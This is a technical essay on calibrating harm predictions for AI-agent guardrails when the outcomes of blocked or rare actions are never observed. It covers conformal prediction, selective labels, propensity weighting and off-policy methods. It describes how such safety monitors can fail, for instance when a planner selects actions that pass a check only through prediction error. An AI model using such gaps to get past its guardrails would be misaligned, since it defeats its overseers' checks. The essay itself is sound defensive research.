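# Calibrating predictions of harm when the outcomes are never observed

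## What calibration needs and which outcomes are missing

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system gives each of 1,000 actions a 2% chance of causing harm, and about 20 of them do, it is well calibrated at 2%. Engineers also use the word for adjusting a predictor until its probabilities match the frequencies of outcomes it didn't see in training. Courts use predictions of harm when they set bail, and lenders use them when they approve loans. Developers now build them into AI agents, which are programs that act on computers or in the physical world with little supervision.

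Both kinds of calibration require harm labels, which are records of whether a given action in a given situation led to harm. Weather forecasters can label every forecast by checking whether it rained. Harm labels are harder to get because people act on predictions of harm. They stop the actions that look most dangerous, and a stopped action has no outcome to record. Catastrophes are also rare, so there are few to count, and some harm goes unrecorded. Researchers have tried to deal with these gaps by reweighting the outcomes they have, bounding the ones they lack, using proxies such as near misses, running simulations, reasoning from theories of how harm occurs, asking experts, or declining to give a number at all.

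The problem is sharpest for guardrails, which estimate the probability that an action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is above a threshold. Many recent guardrails make this estimate with a world model, which predicts what follows from an action and is often learned from data. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for agents built on large language models. The agent proposes an action. The world model takes the current context, the proposed action, the safety rules and a horizon (how many actions ahead to predict). It returns a judgment of whether a future state is risky, a list of the rules that state would violate, and a written rationale. A gate then either allows the action or sends it back for revision, and the revised action goes through the same check. *SafePred* (2026) implements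 this kind of guardrail for agents that operate a computer, and *DreamGuard* (2026) tries to avoid having a language model reason through every step.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious use of a world model, as one of three parts of a quantitative safety guarantee for AI systems. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. The world model is needed because harm depends on outcomes, and without one a verifier can only check how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs.

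Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. Level 0 has no world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At Level 2, a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people can test the system by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed. This level includes Bayesian inference over theories, the idea behind Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal. At Level 3, human experts fully audit the causal models. Level 4 requires formal verification that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world. The language-model guardrails above are at Level 1 at best.

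The guarantee can account for the world model's own unreliability, which partly answers the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%. The natural way to estimate ε is to compare the world model's predictions with what happened, so the formal scheme also needs calibration data, at least below Level 4.

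### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the standard way to turn such comparisons into a guarantee. It uses any predictor's past errors to build prediction sets that contain the true outcome with at least a chosen probability, called coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the split version as follows.

1. Train the predictor on one part of the data and freeze it.
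2. Choose a score that is large when an outcome is surprising given the prediction. For a vehicle's position, the distance between the predicted and actual position will do. For harm or no harm, one can use 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome.
3. Compute the score on n held-out cases with known outcomes.
4. Sort the scores and take as the threshold the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the tolerated miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.05 this is the 951st smallest score.
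5. For a new case, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cases, including the new one, would not change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, the new case's score is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so it falls at or below the threshold with probability 951/1,001, slightly over 95%. The guarantee holds even for a poor predictor, but the sets will be large and uninformative. With too few held-out cases, the rank in step 4 exceeds n and the set must contain every possible outcome. Avoiding this takes at least 19 cases for α = 0.05 and 9,999 for a miss rate of one in 10,000.

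Coverage is an average over cases, so high coverage doesn't guarantee that the prediction sets catch rare harms. Suppose 1% of actions cause harm and a predictor gives every action a 1% probability of harm. This predictor is perfectly calibrated. Harmless cases score 0.01 and harmful ones 0.99. Since about 99% of the held-out cases are harmless, the threshold at α = 0.05 is 0.01, and every prediction set contains only "no harm". Coverage is 99%, above the 95% target, but the sets miss every harmful action.

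Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice when they scored seven prediction models on recorded agent trajectories, using the recorded continuations as labels. Because most of the recorded steps were harmless, a model could be fairly accurate overall and still detect risky cases poorly.

Ideally, coverage would be at least 1 − α in each particular situation. No method can guarantee this for an arbitrary continuous distribution, a result that *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits to Vovk, Lei and Wasserman. Researchers can still measure how far a given method falls short, which is the purpose of *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025). They can also aim for coverage within broad groups. Harmful cases could be one such group, but the calibration set would then need to include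 some.

The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. *TRAQ* (2023), a paper on question answering, points out that it may therefore fail for the particular set in hand. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the cases are drawn independently from one distribution and the scores have no ties, the coverage obtained from a given set of n calibration cases follows a Beta distribution with a mean of about 1 − α and a variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). At α = 0.05, the standard deviation is roughly 2.2 percentage points with 100 cases and 0.7 with 1,000.

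A stricter version deals with this by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage on future cases be at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, and *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) places it among the classical tolerance regions. The procedure changes only slightly. With 1,000 calibration cases and both α and δ at 0.05, the threshold moves from the 951st smallest score to about the 962nd. However, the cases must be independent draws, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) extends the PAC guarantee to coverage at individual inputs.

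### Where the labels exist

All of this requires n cases with known outcomes. Some settings have many of them, such as vehicles and robots that act on camera images.

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) used a short window of recent images to estimate the probability that a system would be safe a set number of steps later. They tested three systems. A simulated racing car was safe if it was on the track, a simulated cart balancing a pole was safe if the pole was within six degrees of upright, and a small physical car with a camera was safe if it was in the right-hand lane. Some predictors used a world model to forecast the future images, or compressed versions of them, and then estimated safety from the forecast. For the racing car, the team collected 240,000 samples for training and 60,000 each for calibration, validation and testing.

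One study first adjusted the raw probabilities on the calibration set. It then divided the validation cases into equal-sized bins, resampled each bin many times, and measured the gap between the average predicted chance of safety and the share of cases that were safe. A conformal threshold on those gaps gave each bin an error bound. At α = 0.05, the bounds contained the true gap on test data 96.24% of the time for the racing car, 96.09% for the cart and 98.52% for the physical car. The racing car's average bound was 0.09, so a predicted 80% chance of staying on the track corresponds to a true chance of about 71% to 89%.

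These results are good, but they concern averages within bins. When the racing-car predictors classified situations as safe or unsafe 180 steps ahead, they misclassified 34% to 54% of the unsafe ones as safe, depending on the design.

The simulator, which has direct access to facts such as the car's position, supplied the labels for the two simulated systems. For the physical car, people labelled more than 10,000 images by hand, which took five to ten hours. Mao and colleagues preferred these systems to existing driving datasets partly because their study needed many safety violations, which are rare in real-world data. The predictor did not interrupt the controller, so if the car left the track, that outcome was available as a label.

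Two studies from 2026 use the calibrated world model to choose actions. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) put conformal bounds on the world model's prediction error and on a classifier that detects violations. They set the classifier's threshold using only images of violations, which avoids the lazy predictor problem. They had these images because they could freely sample configurations, label them with the simulator's known constraint and render them. Their planner kept to the constraints in every trial on two simulated tasks. On a third, moving a cube under a height limit, it did so in 94% of trials, while the same kind of planner without constraints never did.

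*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) calibrated predicted vehicle motion on 1,000 held-out trajectories, again with α = 0.05 and simulator-derived labels. Its parking system violated no constraint in 288 trials. Without the safety check, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer trials ended unsafely.

Kim and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for a trajectory exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, but not simultaneously for every candidate the planner examines. Their tractor-trailer planner samples 640 candidates in each of six rounds before it moves. When a planner searches that many candidates for an efficient route that passes the safety check, it may choose one that passes only because its predicted motion is wrong. The calibration trajectories did not come from such a search. A guardrail also selects based on its predictions, and its selection has a larger effect because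 it determines which outcomes occur at all.

### One outcome per case

Statisticians describe this situation with potential outcomes. For case i and decision d, the potential outcome Yᵢ(d) is what would happen if someone made decision d in that case. A proposed action has one potential outcome if the agent executes it and another if the guardrail blocks it. Only one of the two occurs. The other is counterfactual and stays unknown however good the records are.

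In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to test an AI system against its loan officers' past decisions to approve or deny applications. When the officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could use repayment data to see which decision was right. It had no such data for applications that the officers had denied and the AI would have approved, because those loans were never made.

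Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. An earlier decision determines which cases have a label. The usual example is bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would fail to appear only by releasing that defendant. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds child welfare, where agencies see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the families they investigated. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) shows that a model trained on such data estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of the outcome among cases with features X whose outcomes the decision made observable, when people want P(Y | X), the chance among all cases with those features.

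*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as Y = Z·Y*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if it was observed and 0 if not. A blocked action therefore gets Y = 0, the same label as an executed action that caused no harm. An operator who logs blocked actions as "no incident" is recording outcomes that nobody observed. When a person sets Z, two cases with identical records can still differ in ways that affected the decision, because a judge sees the defendant in court and a reviewer may know things about a request that the log omits.

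A world model trained on logs has the same problem. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, draws on Judea Pearl's work on causation to separate predicting what is likely to happen from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. A model can learn that collisions are associated with poor visibility without capturing how safety would change if visibility got worse. A guardrail has to do the second kind of reasoning, because it must work out what would happen if the agent took a particular action.

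Harm labels are missing for untaken actions, those that someone considered and then blocked, declined or passed over. They can also be missing because the harm is rare. In that case, the agent acted and somebody recorded the outcome, but the harm is so improbable that no record contains it. More data of the same kind would eventually help, but collecting enough could take a long time: if an action has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, 9,600 such actions will pass without one about 91% of the time.

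The third source is harm that occurs but goes unrecorded. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives the example of illness. Whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on money and on how bad the symptoms are, so the recorded cases are a skewed sample of the real ones. The key quantity, the probability that a true case with given features is recorded, is not in the records. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* states that observational data alone cannot reveal a bias in the labels. If one group has fewer recorded diagnoses, its members may be healthier or their doctors may be missing more cases. Finding out which can take a dedicated experiment.

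### Ten thousand proposed actions

An invented example shows how the three gaps appear in a calibration table. A guardrail screens 10,000 proposed actions and blocks every one with a predicted harm probability of 10% or more. It blocks 400, and the agent executes the other 9,600.

| Predicted harm | Average prediction | Proposed | Executed | Recorded harms | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
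| Under 1% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16 | 0.2% |
| 1% to under 5% | 2% | 1,200 | 1,200 | 24 | 2% |
| 5% to under 10% | 7% | 400 | 400 | 28 | 7% |
| 10% to under 50% | 20% | 300 | 0 | | |
| 50% and over | 80% | 100 | 0 | | |

The predictions in the first three rows look as well calibrated as possible, but whether they are depends on operators recording all the harms. If operators notice only half of them, the true counts are 32, 48 and 56, and the guardrail's predictions are half what they should be, but the table would look the same. A separate column for catastrophes would very probably contain three zeros, whether the chance per action was one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

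The last two rows, which cover the actions the operator installed the guardrail to stop, have no recorded harms and no observed frequency. The overall record can't fill them in. Of the 9,600 actions that the guardrail let through, 9,532 did no recorded harm, an accuracy of 99.3%, but that figure doesn't depend on what the 400 blocked actions would have done. If the predictions are right, 140 of the 400 would have caused harm (20% of 300 plus 80% of 100). If the guardrail is badly overcautious, perhaps 4 would have, and if it is not cautious enough, perhaps all 400. The log would be the same in each case. Assuming the recorded harms are complete, the guardrail would have caught 67%, 6% or 85% of the dangerous actions, respectively.

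Conformal guarantees have the same limitation. Prediction sets calibrated on the 9,600 executed actions could contain the true outcome for 95% of them and for none of the 400 blocked ones. Coverage over all 10,000 proposals would then be 91.2%, but nobody could detect the shortfall because the outcomes of blocked actions are never observed. The guarantee doesn't extend to blocked actions because they aren't exchangeable with executed ones: the guardrail is designed to separate them by how dangerous they look.

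Extending the good agreement in the first three rows to the last two requires an assumption, for instance that a predictor which is right at 7% is also right at 80%. That may well be true, but we can't test it with the 9,600 outcomes because none of them came from an action above the threshold. In causal inference, the probability that the deciding policy takes a given action in a given situation is called the propensity. It is zero for every action above the threshold, which violates overlap, the condition that every action of interest has a propensity above zero in every relevant situation. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known difference between the calibration cases and the new ones, but it would need at least a few executed actions in the last two rows to put weight on.

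## Reweighting the outcomes that were observed

Analysts can often learn about blocked actions from similar actions that were executed. If a guardrail blocks 99% of requests to delete a shared folder, the 1% it allows show what tends to happen after such a deletion. If the guardrail decides using only information in the log, then blocked and executed requests with the same logged features have the same chance of causing harm if executed. Executed and blocked actions then differ only in how common each combination of features is, so an analyst can correct for the difference by giving more weight to executed actions of the kinds the guardrail usually blocks.

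This argument is stronger for guardrails than for judges. A guardrail is a program, so its operator can log every input and compute the propensity of every action. The correction needs only those propensities and the observed outcomes, so it works without a simulator, a theory of how harm happens or even a good predictor.

Suppose a guardrail decides partly at random whether an agent executes each request. The agent executes each of 2,000 routine requests with probability 0.5 and each of 1,000 risky requests with probability 0.01. The log contains about 1,000 executed routine requests, 10 of which caused harm, and 10 executed risky requests, 3 of which caused harm. The harm rate among executed requests is 13 in 1,010, or 1.3%. To estimate the rate if the agent had executed all 3,000 requests, each executed request is weighted by one over its propensity, the probability that it would be executed.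 Each routine request then counts as 2 and each risky one as 100, so the estimated harm rate is (10 × 2 + 3 × 100)/3,000, or about 10.7%. A predictor that gave every request a 1.3% chance of harm would look calibrated on the log but would be too low by a factor of about eight. The weighted estimate is unbiased but imprecise, since one more harm among the ten risky requests would raise it to 14%.

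Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting and have long used it to estimate averages. Conformal prediction can use the same weights to build prediction sets for individual cases.

### Counterfactual outcomes as covariate shift

Lei and Candès (2020) worked this out in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* for a treatment that some people receive and others don't. For a guardrail, the treatment is execution. Let X be the features of a request, let T be 1 if the agent executed it and 0 if not, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be the potential outcomes with and without execution. The main assumption is no unmeasured confounding, which means that among requests with the same X, T is independent of the potential outcomes, or (Y(1), Y(0)) ⟂ T | X.

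Under this assumption, the executed cases come from the distribution P(X | T = 1) × P(Y(1) | X). The cases we want to predict come from P(X) × P(Y(1) | X). The second factor is the same in both, so only the distribution of features differs. This is called covariate shift, and Tibshirani and colleagues had already extended conformal prediction to it in 2019. Their method weights each calibration case by the ratio P(X)/P(X | T = 1). By Bayes' rule, that ratio is P(T = 1)/e(x), where e(x) is the propensity of execution. The numerator is the same for every case, and multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't affect the result, so we can use 1/e(x) as the weight.

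That weight is right when the target is the whole population of requests. Lei and Candès also derive the weights for other targets:

| Which requests the sets should cover | Weight of an executed case | At propensity 0.5 | At propensity 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1/e(x) | 2 | 100 |
| Only the blocked ones | (1 − e(x))/e(x) | 1 | 99 |
| Only the executed ones | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the requests will come from a different population, such as next year's users, the weight is 1/e(x) times the ratio of the new feature distribution to the old one.

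The procedure follows split conformal prediction up to the point where the held-out cases have scores, and then changes how the threshold is set:

1. Compute the weight of every calibration case and of the new case.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of all of them, including the new case's.
3. Put each calibration case's share at its score. Put the new case's share at infinity, because its score is unknown and could be arbitrarily large.
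4. Going up from the lowest score, add up the shares until they reach 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold.

With equal weights, every share is 1/(n + 1) and this is the ordinary method.

In the example above, the calibration set has 1,000 cases with weight 2 and 10 with weight 100. A new risky request also has weight 100, which brings the total weight to 3,100. The new request's share, which is placed at infinity, is 100/3,100, or about 3.2%. The finite scores hold the other 96.8%, which is enough for a 95% set but not for a 99% set. The 99% set therefore has an infinite threshold and contains both "harm" and "no harm", so the operator learns nothing from it. A finite threshold at 99% would require at least 79 executed risky requests, which at a propensity of 0.01 means about 7,900 risky requests in total.

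Even the 95% set depends heavily on the ten executed risky requests. Each holds another 3.2% of the weight, so if just one scored above the threshold, 6.5% of the weight would be above it, including the share at infinity. That is more than the 5% allowed, so the threshold can't be lower than the highest of the ten scores. If the target is only the blocked requests, the weights are 1 and 99, the share at infinity rises to 99/2,089, or 4.7%, and the 95% threshold is barely finite. For a new routine request, with the whole population as the target, the share at infinity is only 2/3,002, so both the 95% and 99% sets have finite thresholds.

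I think it's a real merit of the method that it becomes uninformative when it runs out of similar cases.

As the propensity falls towards zero, the share at infinity grows, and at zero the set contains every outcome, so coverage holds trivially. A guardrail with a fixed threshold gives every action above the threshold a propensity of zero. Hidden confounding is harder to detect from the sets. If human reviewers had let the ten risky requests through because of something reassuring that the log omits, the sets would be finite but too optimistic.

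### Known and estimated propensities

In a randomised trial the researchers choose the propensities, so the weights are exact. Lei and Candès show that coverage is then at least 1 − α at any sample size, even if the underlying predictor is completely wrong, although a bad predictor makes the sets wider.

When the analyst has to estimate the propensities, coverage can fall below its target by up to half the average absolute error in the weights, with both the true and estimated weights scaled to average 1. Suppose the analyst in the example estimates the propensity of risky requests as 0.02 when it is really 0.01. Risky requests then get 20% of the calibration weight instead of 33%, and the guaranteed coverage drops from 95% to about 82%.

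Lei and Candès' method also offers some protection against inaccurate propensity estimates. Its predictor estimates a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome, for example the values that the outcome falls below 2.5% and 97.5% of the time. The score is how far the actual outcome lies outside that interval, and it is negative for outcomes inside. The method is "doubly robust", meaning that as the data grow, coverage approaches at least 1 − α if either the propensity estimates or the quantile estimates approach the truth. Accurate propensities correct the mix of cases, as before. With accurate quantiles, 95% of outcomes fall inside the interval in every kind of situation, so the threshold is near zero however the analyst weights the cases. Coverage is then also about right within particular situations, which the standard guarantee doesn't ensure.

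Both the outcome distribution and the propensities are hard to estimate for rare, risky requests. Ten executed cases are too few to learn the tails of the distribution, and telling a propensity of 0.01 from 0.02 takes a lot of data. An operator who knows the guardrail's propensities doesn't need to estimate them.

Lei and Candès tested the method on simulated data, where the true outcomes are available. They used eight scenarios, with 10 or 100 features, independent or correlated features, and noise that was constant or varied between cases. For each scenario they generated 100 data sets of 1,000 cases and checked 95% intervals on 10,000 new cases. The weighted method's coverage was almost exactly 95% in every scenario with each of three predictors. BART, a Bayesian method based on regression trees, also reached 95% when the noise was constant, but fell short when it varied, especially if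 the features were correlated. Its coverage was worst in the noisiest cases. In those cases, the weighted method maintained its coverage when it used random forests or gradient boosting, and even with BART as its predictor it had better coverage than BART alone.

The intervals were also reasonably short. With constant noise, the weighted method using BART produced intervals with an average length close to the best possible, 3.92, although only about 417 of each 1,000 cases had received the treatment.

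However, the propensities in these scenarios were all between 0.25 and 0.5, so no case got more than twice the weight of another. A further experiment, based on a trial of a psychological intervention in schools, concerned the treatment's effect on one individual, which depends on both potential outcomes. In that experiment, Lei and Candès cut off the propensities at 0.1 and 0.9 to guarantee overlap. The results are good evidence that the weighting works when overlap is ample, but none of the experiments involved anything like a guardrail that blocks 99% of a category.

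### Predicting outcomes under a different policy

An operator may also want to know what would happen under a different guardrail, such as one that blocks less, or under a new version of the agent. Guardrails and agents are both policies, which are rules that give each available action a probability in each situation. The behaviour policy produced the log, and the target policy is the one to evaluate. Researchers call the setting a contextual bandit if each case consists of a situation, one action and its outcome.

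Two groups extended conformal prediction to this problem in 2022, and they disagreed about what to model. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, treat a change of policy as a change in how likely each outcome is in a given situation. The weight of a case with features x and outcome y is the probability of y under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy:

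w(x, y) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) π\*(a | x) / Σₐ P(y | x, a) π_b(a | x)

Here π\* is the target policy, π_b is the behaviour policy, and the sums run over the actions a. Outcomes that the target policy makes more common get more weight. Because the weight depends on the outcome, the algorithm has to check every candidate outcome of a new case separately. Taufiq and colleagues used a grid of 100 values in their simulation.

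Lei and Candès' version assumes that the target policy always picks the same action in a given situation. This method allows policies that randomise and actions on a continuous scale, such as drug doses, and it uses the whole calibration set instead of splitting it by action. But it isn't doubly robust, and it needs an estimate of P(y | x, a), the chance of each outcome given the situation and the action, which for a guardrail is roughly the prediction we wanted to check.

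One could skip the calibration and build the sets directly from that estimate. Taufiq and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with four actions, 5,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, repeated ten times. When the target policy was furthest from the behaviour policy, the results were:

| Method | Coverage | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | 91% | 10.0 |
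| Outcome model without calibration | 87% | 8.3 |
| Conformal prediction without weights | 85% | 9.0 |
| Reweighted quantiles that ignore the situation | 94% | 43.1 |

Weighting helped even though the weights came from the same outcome model that did poorly on its own. The team then used a Microsoft data set of 30,000 user–website pairs, in which the action was to recommend one of five websites and the outcome was a relevance score from 0 to 4. Weighted coverage stayed between 89% and 91% for all five target policies. Unweighted coverage rose from 91% to 96% as the policies became more different, whereas in the simulation it had fallen. An operator who ignores a change of policy therefore can't assume that coverage will be too high rather than too low.

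Taufiq and colleagues also describe a version that calibrates separately for each outcome, so that coverage holds among the cases with that outcome. This would rule out a predictor that never includes "harm" in its sets. However, it would need logged actions that did cause harm, and the behaviour policy that chose the logged actions was meant to prevent harm.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) selects a part of the log that looks as if the target policy had produced it, instead of using the outcome model. Simple matching, which draws an action from the target policy for every logged case and keeps the case if the two actions are the same, does not achieve this. Suppose that the behaviour policy chose action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the target policy would choose each half the time. The kept A cases would make up 45% of the log and the kept B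 cases 5%, so 90% of the kept cases would still be A.

The method instead draws actions from an auxiliary policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to its target probability divided by its behaviour probability. In this example, it draws A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. The matfches are then 9% of the log with A and 9% with B, the same equal split as under the target policy, and the method discards the other 82% of cases. The share kept can differ between situations, so the method also weights each kept case by one over that share. These weights depend only on the two policies, so if the operator knows the propensities, coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size, regardless of how the outcomes are distributed.

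In simulations with a 90% coverage target, Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave both methods a wrong model of the outcomes. Intervals built with outcome-dependent weights missed the target, while Zhang and colleagues' intervals reached it. They found the same sensitivity to a wrong model when they repeated the comparison in Taufiq and colleagues' four-action setting.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on data from a short-video platform's experiment, which involved two million daily users and a pop-up that encouraged people to use the search function. They used half of the data to learn a policy for whom to show the pop-up, and the other half to predict how often individual users would search under that policy. Four variants of the method had coverage of 89.6% to 91.0%, against a target of 90%. This was a favourable case for the method because the propensities were known from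 the experiment.

### Sequences of actions

An agent's action may cause harm only in combination with later ones, so operators would like to predict the outcomes of whole sequences. The weight of a sequence is the product of the ratios of target to behaviour probability for its actions. In the example with actions A and B, the ratio is 5 for a logged B and about 0.56 for a logged A, so a sequence of five Bs gets a weight of 3,125 and a sequence of five As gets about 0.05. Longer sequences are also a problem for selecting matching cases. If 18% of the log matches at each decision, only about 0.02% matches at all five.

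Zhang and colleagues call this the curse of horizon, a term from earlier work, and say that nobody can avoid it without further assumptions about the model. Some of their variants reduce it by using all the logged sequences and weighting each one, or by repeating the random selection many times and combining the intervals. With 2,000 simulated sequences of three, four or five decisions, the methods generally reached their 90% target, but the team still considers long sequences an unsolved problem.

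Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, studied longer ones. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Their prediction is about the total reward over H steps. The weight for a starting state x and a total reward y is the average, over logged trajectories with that start and that total, of the product

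π(a₁ | x₁)/π_b(a₁ | x₁) × … × π(a_H | x_H)/π_b(a_H | x_H)

where π is the target policy. The averaging helps, but the largest possible weight still grows exponentially with H. If the behaviour policy picks uniformly among 10 actions, the bound over 40 steps is 10⁴⁰.

The weights grow much more slowly when the two policies are similar. Foffano and colleagues give a formula that bounds the weights for policies that follow a fixed rule but sometimes pick an action at random instead. Suppose there are 10 actions and the behaviour policy picks at random 40% of the time. If the target policy picks at random 45% of the time, the weights are at most about 110 over 40 steps. At 65%, the bound is about 270 million. Over 200 steps, the bound is 17 billion even for the target policy that picks at random 45% of the time.

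These weights are also hard to learn. When the policies differ and the horizon is long, most of the products are close to zero and a few are very large, so a neural network trained to predict them tends to output zero. Foffano and colleagues report that the simulation-based estimate Taufiq and colleagues used for single decisions doesn't work here at all.

The experiments used a standard inventory problem, in which an agent decides each day how much stock to buy while demand varies. The horizons were 20 and 40 steps, and the target was 90% coverage. The behaviour policy chose at random 40% of the time, while the target policy's share of random choices varied between 15% and 65%. Results were averaged over 30 runs. At 20 steps, the conformal method with the usual score kept its coverage, but its intervals stayed centred on what the behaviour policy would have earned, so they widened as the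 policies diverged. Using separate thresholds for the lower and upper ends let the intervals shift, which made them shorter and improved coverage. A comparison method that used reweighted quantiles without a conformal step lost coverage as the policies diverged, and did so very quickly at 40 steps.

Stock levels have only a few possible values, so many logged trajectories share a starting state and a total reward. An agent that writes code or sends messages rarely repeats a trajectory. For such agents, reweighting looks practical for single actions and short sequences, or when the new policy differs only slightly from the old one.

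### A guarantee for one particular log

*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) extends the stricter PAC guarantee, which applies to the particular log in hand, to predictions about a different policy.

Rejection sampling can correct for the difference between the behaviour policy, which produced the logged cases, and the target policy. For each logged case, the method divides the target policy's probability of the logged action by the behaviour policy's. It then keeps the case with probability equal to this ratio divided by B, the largest ratio possible. The kept cases are independent draws from the distribution that the target policy would have produced, so a binomial calculation can set the threshold, as in the PAC procedure for an unchanged policy.

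The procedure discards most of the data in the example with routine and risky requests. If the target policy is to execute everything, the ratio is 2 for an executed routine request, 100 for an executed risky one and 0 for a blocked one, so B is 100. The procedure keeps all 10 risky requests and about 2% of the 1,000 routine ones, leaving about 30 cases. A PAC set with 95% coverage and 95% confidence needs at least 59 cases to exclude any outcome, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With 30, the set has to contain every outcome, although the same log gave a finite set under the weaker guarantee. On average the procedure keeps one logged request in B, so a single category with a propensity of 0.001 would reduce the usable data to a thousandth of the log.

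If the operator has to estimate the behaviour policy, the guarantee loosens by the average absolute error in the ratios. Wan and colleagues tested this situation in a simulation with 2,000 cases, half of them for calibration, an 80% coverage target and 1,000 repetitions. When they gave Taufiq and colleagues' method a wrong outcome model, its coverage generally fell short of 80%. The rejection-sampling intervals reached 80% in most runs, and raising the confidence level from 50% to 99% made them only moderately longer. The actions were numbers, and the target policy chose from a narrower range than the behaviour policy, around the same centre, so no ratio exceeded 4. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that discarding data makes their intervals more conservative, and this would matter far more if the largest ratio were 100.

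### Choosing actions by their prediction sets

A planner that uses its predictions to choose an action, such as Kim and colleagues' parking planner, can lose the coverage guarantee even when every action's sets have the right coverage. Suppose there are two possible actions, and each one's set misses the true outcome in 5% of situations, but never in the same situations. A set that wrongly leaves out "harm" makes its action look safe. A planner that selects actions that look safe could therefore pick the action with the faulty set whenever there is one, and the sets for its chosen actions would miss the true outcome in 10% of situations. The possible error grows with the number of actions.

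Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, address this by changing what the sets have to cover. Their cautious decision rule compares the worst outcome in each action's prediction set and chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. They then require the chosen action's set to contain that action's outcome with probability at least 1 − α, a condition they call policy-coupled coverage. If it holds, the actual outcome will be at least as good as the worst outcome in the chosen set with probability at least 1 − α.

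They prove that if a decision-maker knows only this coverage, the cautious rule has the best worst-case performance of any rule. They also show that the best floor attainable with well-designed prediction sets is as high as the best attainable by optimising decisions directly.

The requirement is circular because the sets determine the choice of action, and that choice determines which outcomes the sets must cover. Zheng and Jin remove the circularity by splitting the log into three parts. They use the first part to model the outcomes of each action and the second to fix the decision rule. In the third, they keep only the cases where the logged action matches the rule's choice, weight each case by one over its propensity, and adjust the sets without changing which action the rule picks. When the propensities are known, this gives the required coverage at any sample size.

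In a simulation with three actions, four outcomes and 30,000 cases, repeated 20 times, coverage closely followed the target at every level from 80% to 98%. A method that built one prediction set per situation, regardless of the action, fell slightly below the target. The same kind of outcome model without calibration also missed the target.

 Zheng and Jin's method also guaranteed the highest average floor of the three.

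Zheng and Jin then used data from a marketing experiment in which a retailer emailed a randomly chosen two thirds of 64,000 customers. The outcome was whether the customer visited the website. They assigned a value of 0.9 to an email followed by a visit, 0.1 to an email without a visit, 0.25 to a visit without an email, and 0.4 to neither. Coverage was again close to the target. The method that ignored the action had coverage above the target and a lower average floor.

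The improvement had two sources. At strict coverage levels, both methods emailed very few people, but Zheng and Jin's method more often narrowed the set for customers it didn't email to "no visit", which guarantees 0.4 instead of 0.25. At looser levels, it emailed more customers, nearly all of whom had sets containing only "visit", which guarantees 0.9.

Every customer in that experiment had at least a one in three chance of getting each treatment, so no weight was above 3. Reweighting would work less well for an operator who wants to replace a strict guardrail with a more permissive one. The last step uses only logged cases in which the old guardrail did what the new rule would do. There would be plenty of these for requests that both would allow, but few or none for requests that only the new rule would allow.

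## Bounding the outcomes that were not observed

Suppose a guardrail blocks 4% of the actions an agent proposes, and 1% of the remaining actions cause harm. If the agent executed every proposed action, the overall harm rate would be between 0.96% and 4.96%. The actions that were allowed contribute 0.96 percentage points (96% × 1%). The blocked actions would add nothing if they were all harmless and 4 points if they were all harmful.

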